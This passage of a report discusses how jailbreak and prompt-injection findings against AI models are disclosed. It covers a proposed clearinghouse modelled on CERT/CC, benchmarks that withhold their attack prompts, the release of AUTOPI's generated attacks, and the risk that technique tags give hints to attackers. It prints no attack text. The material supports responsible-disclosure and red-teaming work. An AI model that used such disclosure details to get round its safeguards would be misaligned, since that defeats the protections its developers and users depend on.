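Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some information under an agreement that the Forum announced in March 2025, according to its *Publications* page. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much members use the agreement. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company and publish figures on how common jailbreaks are and how long fixes take. They base the idea on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that academic researchers released in July 2026, already sends AI vulnerability reports to CERT/CC.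 Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this because they find and report jailbreaks, but outside researchers do need such figures to check companies' claims.

The case for withholding details is stronger for jailbreaks than for most malware records, because publishing a jailbreak's text gives every reader a working copy. A malware file's hash helps defenders recognise the file without giving anyone the program. Attackers who get the original can make variants of it, as happened with Mirai. Even a detection rule can reveal too much if its keywords quote the important part of a prompt.

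Maple and colleagues withhold the MLCommons benchmark's prompts, templates, code and detailed settings, and do not disclose which specific attacks they used. They share the evidence only with approved auditors and trusted researchers. Withholding these details also makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test, but most readers can't judge whether the one or two attacks from a category represent it fairly. For prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis instead released AUTOPI's code and generated attacks so that others could reproduce their results.

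Family labels let researchers report a jailbreak publicly without giving readers a prompt to copy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. A public entry could list the technique tags, the affected models and versions, the dates of the report and the fix, and the severity and the date it was assessed. Readers could then count findings by family and see which techniques recur.

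Such an entry still gives attackers a hint. Someone who learns that a certain type of encoding defeats a named model has far fewer ideas to try, so even the technique tags may need to be withheld until the model is fixed. Copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded may never be fixed, so there may be no date after which it is safe to publish a prompt that works on them.
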